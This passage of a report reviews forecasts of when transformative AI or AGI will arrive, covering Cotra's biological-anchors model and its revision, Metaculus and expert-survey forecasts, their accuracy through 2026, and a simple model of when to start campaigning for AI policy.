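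Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in 2022 on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky had called this kind of forecast a trick that never works, and Alexander titled his review *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*. He later recalled that he had found the approach deeply unintuitive.

### The revision of August 2022

Two years after finishing the draft, Cotra published new personal timelines. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved from 2050 to 2040, but her probabilities for nearer dates changed most. Her estimate for 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%. She calculated that this increase meant treating what she had learned since the draft as about three times as likely if transformative AI would arrive by 2036 than if it would not. For 2050, the ratio was only 1.5.

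Some readers found it odd that Cotra's probability of transformative AI rose by nearly four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one a year in the 2040s. Cotra answered that spending on training was growing fast from a low base and could not keep growing that fast indefinitely. She argued that if tens of billions of dollars had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s or 2050s, further increases would be harder to fund. She agreed that she was unsure how this worked out in detail.

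Her reasons for an earlier date appear below roughly in her own order of importance, followed by two reasons for a later one.

| Reason | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough to transform the world | Earlier | Rethinking |
| The first such systems need not learn new skills efficiently, so short horizons are more plausible | Earlier | Rethinking |
| A scaled-up language model deserves its own anchor | Earlier | Rethinking |
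| Profits and AI tools could speed up investment and research | Earlier | Rethinking |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Earlier | New results |
| Models beat forecasts on several benchmarks | Earlier | New results |
| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed | Earlier | Corrected input |
| Chinchilla showed that large models need more data | Later | New results |
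| Few language models had become valuable products | Later | New observation |

In 2020 Cotra pictured AI that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought AI that could do most machine-learning research would be enough. If such systems made the field ten times faster, a decade of further work on an AI scientist would take a year. Automating one field should need a smaller network than automating all of them, and programming experiments give quick feedback, so this change lowered both F and H. One reader objected that AI research is often limited by computing power rather than people, which would make the speed-up much smaller.

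The second reason follows from the first. Cotra had decided that transformative AI could arrive without the ability to learn new skills efficiently. She had seen little evidence that training a network to have that ability would take less compute than she had thought. The new language-model anchor went further in the same direction and allowed for about one second per data point, compared with a median of 32 seconds under the short-horizon hypothesis.

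The four biggest changes to Cotra's forecast came from reconsidering what counts as transformative and how research responds to money. She had already discussed GPT-3 in the original report, so it was not new information in 2022. The continued success of scaling changed her view only modestly, because her 2020 model already gave an 80% chance that scaling up existing methods by a large but not astronomical amount would work. She was less sure how to interpret the benchmark results and thought they perhaps deserved more weight than she had given them.

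Chinchilla let developers get more from their compute, but it pushed Cotra's forecast later because her model assumes a network of fixed, brain-like size. If training data must grow in proportion to the number of parameters rather than to its 0.8 power, a network 1,700 times the size of GPT-3 takes about four times as much compute to train. At the rates in the worked example, this delays the forecast by two to three years. Cotra's original range had already allowed for proportional growth, so the actual effect was probably smaller. Correcting the 2020 price of compute moved the forecast about four years earlier at the same rates, which more than offset the delay.

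Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a reason to change her mind too slowly. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and she had heard constant criticism that hers were too long and very little that they were too short. She said she spent most of her time imagining worlds where AI moved fast. Her estimates were therefore not independent of the views of her community, whose timelines were also getting shorter.

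### What Cotra thought people should do

Cotra was unsure how much her revision mattered for decisions, and she did not use it to recommend a law, a regulation or a campaign. It made her own career choices since 2020 look better. In theory it also gave Open Philanthropy a reason to move money from causes such as biological risk to AI risk, but the foundation already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked the capacity to find and assess grants.

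She expected the biggest practical effect to be that she and others would be "more forceful and less sheepish about expressing urgency" when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy. She was also considering whether fairly limited AI systems could make rapid progress on alignment in the months before dangerous ones appeared. She mentioned shutting down all data centres only in a footnote, as an example of something that might still help at a very late stage.

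The forecast also left out regulation. In the 2020 report, Cotra did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research. One reader of the revision pointed out that chip factories are expensive, conspicuous and easy for governments to control, and that a 20-year delay would make every such forecast look wrong. Another replied that politics would prevent any serious response until it was too late. Cotra's dates are therefore best read as estimates that assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. A campaigner could use them to argue for slowing it down, but Cotra did not do so in the revision.

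### Which inputs were right

In February 2026, Alexander returned to the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible and that most opinion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Because AGI had not yet arrived, he could only compare Cotra's forecast with newer ones, but he could check her inputs against five years of data.

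Many of Cotra's assumptions had held up. Progress had come largely from building bigger data centres, as she expected, and her projections of spending and computing prices were close to what happened. Improvements in algorithms had also acted like a multiplier on compute, the assumption Yudkowsky distrusted most. From around 2024, models increasingly used extra computing time when answering, but Alexander thought this was too small a change to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted.

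The large error was in the speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this than on any other main component. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match the 2012 one. The best needed 44 times less, which meant the compute required had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet aim at transformative AI. Her figure amounted to an improvement of about 30% a year, compared with about 70% in the study. According to Epoch's data, the actual figure was about 200%. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was an easy one.

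According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute, counting both hardware and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and much of the rest came from longer training runs, which she had not modelled. GPT-3 was 11 orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon requirement. At 10.7-fold growth a year, developers would reach that requirement in about 11 years, around 2031.

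A more formal recalculation in 2025 gave a similar date, 2030. John Crox put Epoch's measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, in which AI helps to speed up AI research. Davidson's update had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Alexander thought the argument over anchors had mattered much less than it seemed to at the time. The very high and very low ones roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed the result. That judgement depends partly on hindsight, because switching between the short and medium horizons moved the forecast date by about 15 years at the rates in the worked example, but by less than four at the growth rate that actually occurred.

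Alexander thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the need for a new paradigm but right that the date was probably too late. He thought Nostalgebraist had put too much emphasis on Moore's law but had correctly suspected that one or two uncertain numbers could determine the result. Among the critics, he was most impressed by Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who used two more years of data, expected faster algorithmic progress and put the median at 2036. Hobbhahn had also complained that Cotra entered key rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

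Some of this was already known when Cotra revised her timelines in 2022. A reader asked under her post whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data suggested one year. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputed even Alexander's partial defence of the model, and others have argued about how strongly the model influenced funders. The direction of the error is harder to dispute. The worst of the model's guessed inputs made its date too late, yet people who dismissed the forecast because its inputs were guesses had often concluded that they didn't need to worry.

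## What forecasting platforms and expert surveys said

Cotra's dates came from one person's model. Other forecasts came from the forecasting site Metaculus, surveys of AI researchers, and small groups of experienced forecasters, and these changed at different times. On Metaculus, most of the shift towards earlier dates came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. AI researchers as a group hardly changed their answers until after the release.

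### How Metaculus makes a forecast

Anyone can join Metaculus and submit a forecast. On a question about a date, users spread their probability over a range of years. The site combines their answers into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The nth forecast, counting from the oldest, has a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 300 forecasters, the newest 18 have more than 40% of the weight, so a small number of new forecasts can move the result within days.

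Metaculus users submit forecasts rather than trade. Each user has one current forecast on a question and earns points for accuracy only when the question resolves, which for AGI may take decades. In a prediction market, by contrast, a trader who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, and can bet more when more confident. Until November 2024 Metaculus also calculated a separate "Metaculus Prediction" that favoured users with good track records, but this made little difference. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction.

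The site has two well-known questions on the date of AGI, one with easier criteria. This weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened in January 2020. It requires a single system that can pass a Turing test (holding a conversation well enough for judges to take it for a human), interpret ambiguous sentences, answer SAT maths questions from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must also be able to explain what it does.

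The strong question requires a harder, "adversarial" Turing test. According to the copy of the question on Manifold, a prediction market, the test lasts two hours and allows text, images and audio, and the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also have expert knowledge of many subjects, be able to pass programming interviews, and control a robot well enough to assemble a physical model from instructions.

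An AI system could meet the weak criteria without having much effect on the economy. When the weak forecast dropped in April 2022, Ryan Carey warned that its four tasks were "already almost solved" and that a system that solved all four still could not automate all human work. Both forecasts are also for the date the public learns of the system, which could be later than when a company builds it.

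### The weak forecast from 2020 to 2023

The median on the weak question started at 2050 or a little later, based on only about 20 forecasters, and fell sharply after GPT-3. Alexander's 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly*, which traced the site's chart, put the low point at 2033. Greg Colbourn, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, put it at 2032 in August 2020. The median climbed back to 2047 by October 2021, although AI models had not become less capable. Colbourn wondered whether people had expected OpenAI to announce GPT-4 by then.

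On 12 April 2022, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported that the median had dropped again, by six years to 2036. That was still four years later than its low point in 2020. By 31 October it had fallen to 2028, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave a median of January 2026, compared with October 2042 a year earlier.

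The weak forecast had therefore fallen by about 14 of those 16 or so years before ChatGPT's release. Alexander likewise found that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had much effect on it. The strong forecast fell from mid-2057 in spring 2022 to 2040 at the end of that October, and then to October 2031 in spring 2023. Roughly a third of that fall, a larger share than for the weak forecast, came after the October reading, the last before ChatGPT. The weak forecast did not change comparably over the rest of 2023 and 2024, and its median on Metaculus in December 2024 was December 2026.

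Most commenters attributed the April drop to the release of Google's PaLM. One forecaster Alexander quoted thought Google could now improve its models almost automatically by spending more money, without waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Another had expected the scaling laws to hold, but changed his forecast because the new results reduced his doubt. A third, one of the site's top 100 users, thought the crowd's forecast had been very different from the field's views beforehand and perhaps still was.

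PaLM may not explain when forecast AGI dates began to move earlier. A comment on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) included a chart of the forecasts for strong AGI. Gwern noticed that the dates moved later throughout 2021, then began moving earlier near the end of the year, months before PaLM, and could not think of any event to explain the change. Another reader thought the data were too noisy to identify the month it began.

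The trend itself could predict little, because most of the fall was one large step and extending it gave absurd results. In the same discussion, the commenter who made the chart fitted a straight line to it and found that the forecast date for AGI was moving about five and a half years earlier each year. At that rate, the forecast date would match the current date in October 2025. When he used only the forecasts from 2022 onwards, the line put AGI's arrival on 31 October 2023.

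The crowd's forecasts were also inconsistent. In March 2023 the site's users expected strong AGI about eight years after weak AGI but, on a separate question, expected superintelligence only 42.6 months after weak AGI. One reader pointed out that superintelligence should not arrive before strong AGI.

Alexander thought the record was unimpressive. Users had cut about 20 years from the forecast after GPT-3, added 15 back "for approximately no reason", and then gone lower than before because of papers that mostly confirmed what people already suspected. If the 2023 estimate was right, the 2020 estimate was off by about 25 years.

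### New forecasters or changed minds?

A median forecast can move because forecasters change their predictions or because new forecasters join. The economist Basil Halperin raised the second possibility in a comment on Leong's 2022 post, noting that the number of forecasters on the weak question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. Another commenter thought about 60 of them had arrived within a few days, after alarmed posts on the forum LessWrong and publicity from Alexander's blog. That commenter could not tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully about the new papers or were following the crowd.

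The weighting formula makes this a serious problem because, if the 70 newcomers also made the 70 most recent forecasts, they had about 87% of the total weight. They could have moved the median even if none of the other 284 people had changed their minds. By spring 2023 the question had 747 forecasters, so more than half had joined since the April drop.

Some existing forecasters did change their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, returned to the question of AGI timelines in April and May 2022 after about two years away. He already had short timelines, and he said his revision came mostly from thinking the question through again. He thought this was common, because a big announcement prompts people to revisit forecasts they have neglected.

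In July 2020, Metaculus opened a question on when its top forecasters would expect AGI as of 1 July 2022. The crowd's final median was May 2035, but the answer turned out to be June 2030. The wording differs from that of the weak question, so the dates are not strictly comparable. Still, forecasters with strong records expected AGI at least as early as the crowd did, which is hard to explain if the fall was due only to excited newcomers. Newcomers and existing forecasters who changed their minds probably both contributed, but the published counts don't show how much each did.

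### AI researchers moved later

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Its main question was about high-level machine intelligence, which it defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is much harder to meet than that of either Metaculus question. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone had adopted them.

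| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3 May to 28 June | 12 June to 3 August | 11 to 24 October |
| Researchers who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Conferences and journals | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

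*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which put the 50% date 45 years away, in 2061. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave 2059, which became 2060 after corrections to the data. The date had moved by one year over a period that included GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM. The third survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), found that it had moved 13 years earlier in 14 months.

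Those 14 months included the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rival chatbots, as well as two widely publicised open letters about AI risk. The 2022 survey opened two months after PaLM, so the results that had shifted Metaculus forecasts did not noticeably shift researchers' forecasts. The surveys cannot separate the effect of the new systems from that of the public argument about them.

The larger sample in 2023 is an unlikely explanation. AI Impacts had added four conferences and journals, but respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the other respondents. However, the surveys mostly reached different people each time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) matched 49 people's answers from the 2016 survey with their answers three years later, but both sets of answers predate GPT-3.

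The exact dates depend heavily on how the question was worded. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of arrival within fixed numbers of years. Both wordings should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 the first implied a 50% date 17 years away and the second 34 years away. AI Impacts averaged the two. The gap between the wordings is larger than the 13-year shift, but even 34 years is less than the combined figure of 37 in 2022, so the direction of the shift is fairly certain.

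Asking about full automation of labour changed the forecasts even more. This question asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is almost the same as doing every task, yet respondents put it about 70 years later. AI Impacts could not explain the gap but suggested that thinking first about particular jobs, such as surgeon or truck driver, might have made people more cautious. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, added that fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves also requires judgement.

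The 10% dates in the table may matter more for policy than the 50% dates, and they have changed less. In 2023 researchers put the 10% date at 2027, two years later than they had in 2016. The expected dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, also moved by only one year on average between 2022 and 2023, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Dates for tasks already expected soon have less room to move, but the 13-year change in the headline date may partly reflect a change in researchers' general impression of AI.

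Researchers' level of alarm changed little as their timelines shortened. In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and about 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress than the current pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 38% said faster progress would.

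### Superforecasters and experts disagree

Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 of them together with 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for persuasive explanations. Long-range forecasts could not be checked for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for how well they predicted other forecasters' answers, a method called "reciprocal scoring".

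For the tournament's AGI question, a system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, as was the median of the nine AI specialists who answered.

These criteria are harder than those of the weak Metaculus question but easier than those of the strong one. On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus median was 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one. The superforecasters' date was 2060, whereas agreement with the Metaculus crowd would have put it between those two medians.

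Discussion reduced the spread of the superforecasters' answers by 38%, while the spread among AI specialists grew by 35%. Hadshar reported that the two sides mainly disagreed about whether recent progress was a good guide and whether scaling would keep working without new breakthroughs.

The superforecasters' answers were also inconsistent. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined this time as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the economy just as much. The experts gave it 25%. Only about 26% of superforecasters thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, yet about 38% agreed with a statement that it would arrive by the end of 2072. They also put the chance of a year with more than 15% economic growth at 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although the chance cannot be lower over the longer period. This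 survey offered no rewards for accuracy, and many respondents may not have given the questions much thought.

Other skilled forecasters came to a very different view. Samotsvety (2023), a small forecasting group, met on 21 January 2023, after Epoch AI asked it for an update, to forecast when a system would be able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% who could consult experts. The group gave a 10% chance by 2026 and 50% by 2041, according to Future Matters' *AI timelines, AI skepticism, and lock-in*. It gave a 31% chance by 2030, while the superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI existed.

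The main forecasts from these years, in order of date, were:

| Date of forecast | Group | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 |
| Early 2020 | Metaculus users | Weak AGI | About 2050 |
| August 2020 | Metaculus users | Weak AGI | 2032 |
| October 2021 | Metaculus users | Weak AGI | 2047 |
| April 2022 | Metaculus users | Weak AGI | 2036 |
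| June–August 2022 | AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| October 2022 | Metaculus users | Weak AGI | 2028 |
| October 2022 | Metaculus users | Strong AGI | 2040 |
| October 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | Turing test, knowledge, programming and a video game | 2060 |
| October 2022 | Tournament experts | Turing test, knowledge, programming and a video game | 2046 |
| January 2023 | Samotsvety | Turing test against a top-5% human | 2041 |
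| Spring 2023 | Metaculus users | Weak AGI | January 2026 |
| Spring 2023 | Metaculus users | Strong AGI | October 2031 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |

In spring 2023, a campaigner could therefore cite a respectable forecast of 2026 and a sceptic one of 2060. Some of the difference arose because the forecasts used different milestones, but much of it was real disagreement.

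### How accurate the forecasters were

Nobody can yet score most of these dates, but people have scored the same groups' forecasts of smaller steps. Alexander and two other judges checked the 32 tasks in the AI Impacts surveys. The 2016 respondents had done well, with six tasks arriving before their 50% date and six after it. They had correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

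The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine of the tasks had happened by the time Alexander wrote, all earlier than the respondents expected, and they had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had happened before the survey started. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT completed five more tasks about three months after the survey closed, although respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

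Alexander suspected that people were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem. If an event happens in 2023, someone who always answers "six years" will be off by one year in 2016 and by five years in 2022. Respondents in 2022 partly fit this pattern. Their predicted dates for the 32 tasks were a median of three years later than those given six years earlier. This would also help explain why researchers' headline date did not shift in response to GPT-3.

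The Metaculus crowd has a better record on short-range AI questions. Vasco Grilo compared its forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple rule based on past frequencies. The crowd beat the rule on AI, but by a smaller margin than on questions in general. There were only 56 AI questions, and they may have been harder than the others.

By 2026, forecasters usually erred by underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion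 by July.

Todd was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most, but he predicted a score of only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. AI reached 94% by September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a difficult programming test. AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025.

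The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected it to be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million reward each. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

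These results favour the people who thought AI would advance quickly, but they don't settle when AGI will come. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will be able to replace human workers. Most forecasters, including Todd, had correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

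### Expectations in 2026

Forecasts in 2026 still differ widely. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, predicts some of the earliest dates. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progresses extremely fast. One of the project's milestones is the "Automated Coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

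In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates for this milestone about a year and a half earlier (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). They had found that the length of programming task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously assumed. By August, the median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Lifland also gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070. The three judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

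Larger panels expect AGI much later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most members of its panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave this agreement an 80% chance of coming before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047, so they no longer expected AGI later than the experts did.

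Metaculus users have stayed close to the dates they reached in 2023. Their median date for strong AGI was October 2031 in spring 2023, June 2033 in October 2025, and September 2032 in a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026. Their median for weak AGI had moved from January 2026 to October 2027 by October 2025. They made their major revision in 2022 and early 2023, and the much more capable systems released since then have not led them to expect AGI any earlier.

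## How a nearer date changes the value of waiting

By the summer of 2022, many forecasters expected advanced AI years sooner than they had in 2020. A nearer date makes it riskier to delay advocacy in order to learn more, because a law that comes into force after the technology arrives is of little use. Waiting could still be the right choice if another year of learning would improve the law enough.

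### Early and late work

Ord (2014) considered this trade-off long before GPT-3 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, where he asked when to do different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival. His main reason for delay was "nearsightedness", the difficulty of seeing what form a distant threat will take. In his example, someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer might later learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

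He also gave four reasons to start early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course soon. People who acquire skills or influence early have longer to use them. Efforts to recruit others can compound, so an hour spent on them might yield a hundred hours of work later. Some projects also have stages that people must complete in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this last reason, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

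Ord concluded that people should first build up resources with many uses, such as money, advocates and political influence, and leave most of the specific work until later. He assumed a fairly distant date, citing a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading AI researchers. That left about 25 to 35 years. In 2022, Cotra's revised median for transformative AI, a different milestone, was only 18 years away. When the date is nearer, the threat is easier to see and recruitment has less time to compound. On Ord's reasoning, both changes favour moving some effort from building resources to specific work.

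In another version of the essay, Ord added an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some specific work early as a hedge. If AI arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra hour of work will have counted for more. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt argued that people might be neglecting scenarios in which AI comes soon. Even if those scenarios are unlikely, nobody will have time to prepare for them later if they do happen.

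Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* questions whether people should focus on the early scenarios. If AI does not fully automate AI research until 2045, people working on safety will have had 20 more years to understand the problem and gather resources. They could achieve more in that world, although a more crowded field might leave them fewer good ways to spend their money.

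### A rule for when to start

Ord described these effects in words and suggested that quantitative models might add something. The simple model below is this report's own and applies his trade-off to a campaign for a policy.

Suppose a group starts pressing for a policy in year s. The policy takes effect after a lead time of L years, and it helps only if AI arrives later than that. S(t) is the chance that AI has not arrived by year t. The quality q(s) is the good that the best policy people can design by year s would do if it were in force in time. The value of starting in year s is then:

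V(s) = S(s + L) × q(s)

Waiting raises q, because people learn more, but lowers S, because the policy takes effect later. Differentiating V and dividing by V gives the proportional change in value for each year of delay:

V′/V = q′/q − h(s + L)

Here h is the hazard rate, the chance that AI arrives in a given year if it has not already arrived. The group should wait as long as the yearly proportional gain in quality is greater than h at s + L.

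The risk added by delaying work on a policy depends on the hazard rate for AGI in the year the policy would have taken effect. If a policy takes ten years to put in place, starting in 2023 instead of 2022 leaves the world without it from 2032 to 2033. The added risk is the chance that AGI arrives during that gap.

### Cotra's two forecasts in the model

Cotra's forecasts show how much a nearer date changes the value of waiting. In 2020 she gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. In 2022 she gave it 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The calculation below assumes that the probability starts at zero in 2022 and rises in a straight line from each figure to the next.

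The 2020 report gives about an 8% chance that somebody could afford enough compute for transformative AI by 2030. The chance of transformative AI itself by then was probably somewhat lower, because a developer would still have to build and train the system.

| Campaign starting in 2022 | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year lead time: chance that AI arrives before the policy | 10% | 22% |
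| Ten-year lead time: hazard rate in 2032 | 1.3% a year | 4.3% a year |
| Three-year lead time: chance that AI arrives before the policy | 3% | 6% |
| Three-year lead time: hazard rate in 2025 | 1.0% a year | 2.0% a year |

With a ten-year lead time, the relevant year in the 2022 forecast is 2032. The forecast probability of AI rises by 20 percentage points over the six years from 2030, or 3.3 points a year, and reaches about 22% by 2032. That leaves a 78% chance that AI has not arrived, so the hazard rate is 3.3 divided by 0.78, or 4.3% a year.

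The revision therefore roughly tripled the risk of a year's delay, though the exact ratio depends on the interpolation. Cotra's 2020 curve for affordable compute also has points for 2031 and 2032, which imply a hazard rate of about 1.7%. Using that rate, the risk rose by a factor of 2.5.

A loss of 4.3% for each year of waiting is still not very high. Under either forecast, the group should wait if a year of research and discussion would make the eventual policy 10% better, and start at once if it would make the policy only 1% better. Cotra's revision changes the answer only for people who expect a yearly improvement between 1.3% and 4.3%.

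A group that waited four years, until 2026, would get its policy in 2036 instead of 2032. To make up for the delay, the policy would have to be about 5% better under the 2020 forecast and about 20% better under the 2022 forecast.

Three years would be a short lead time, as the European Union's AI law took more than three years to go from a first proposal to entry into force. With that lead time, each year of waiting adds about 2 percentage points to the chance that policy comes too late, based on the newer forecast. Cotra also gave a 10% chance by about 2026, though she soon thought this a little high. Including it raises the increase to 2.7 points a year.

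The rule compares starting now with starting slightly later, so it can miss the best date if the hazard rate rises and then falls. In Cotra's 2022 forecast, the hazard rate reaches 7.5% just before 2040 and then drops to 2%. With a ten-year lead time, a group expecting policy to improve by 4% a year should start in 2022, but under the rule it should wait if it has still not started by 2031. This odd result reflects the forecast more than policy, because it comes from the drop that Cotra's readers had questioned.

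Nobody has measured how fast q grows. In 2021 Muehlhauser suspected that veterans of the field agreed even less about goals than before, which gives little reason to think learning was fast. If q was positive and not growing, waiting was already a mistake on the 2020 forecast. But a nearer date may itself speed up learning, because the nearsightedness Ord describes fades as a threat approaches, and because people could learn things from GPT-3 that they could not have learned from the systems of 2014. News of a nearer date can therefore raise both sides of the comparison.

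People may also learn less in a year without a campaign than in a year with one. A commenter replied to Ord in 2014 that people can learn things from concrete work that they would never learn from abstract theorising, and that such work attracts people who want to do it. In 2021 Hilton similarly complained that hardly anyone had looked for good policies. If people mainly learn by drafting rules and showing them to officials, the gain in q comes from starting early.

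### Laws that go out of date

A law about a fast-changing technology may soon be obsolete, but the model assumes that a policy, once in force, stays useful until AI arrives. Dropping this assumption considerably changes the effect of a nearer date.

Suppose a law is useful for only ten years after it takes effect. A campaign that starts in 2022 with a ten-year lead time is then useful only if AI arrives between 2032 and 2042. The chance of this is about 20% on Cotra's 2020 forecast and about 30% on her 2022 forecast. The nearer date therefore raises the campaign's value by about half, whereas in the original model it lowers the value by about 13%.

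The nearer forecast also makes waiting a worse choice. On the 2020 forecast, a year's delay would have moved the law's ten useful years to a period when AI was more likely to arrive, so the group should have waited even if it expected to learn nothing. On the 2022 forecast, delay moves those years past the period of greatest danger, so waiting is justified only if the policy improves by nearly 8% a year. These numbers depend heavily on the disputed drop after 2040. Still, the case for a short-lived law changes far more with the forecast than the case for a lasting one does.

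### The cost of a bad law

A policy can also do harm. A law with the same odds as Muehlhauser's risky grant, a 40% chance of 100 units of good and a 30% chance of 100 units of harm, has an expected value of 10 units. If a year of study cuts the chance of harm from 30% to 27%, the expected value rises to 13 units. That 30% gain is about seven times the 4.3% lost by waiting.

Learning more matters less for a law that could do no harm. If such a law has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good, its expected value is 40 units. Raising that chance by three percentage points adds 7.5%, only a little more than the value lost by waiting. The closer a policy's expected harm comes to cancelling its expected good, the stronger the case for learning more first. If the expected harm is greater than the expected good, the group should not press for the policy, whatever the date.

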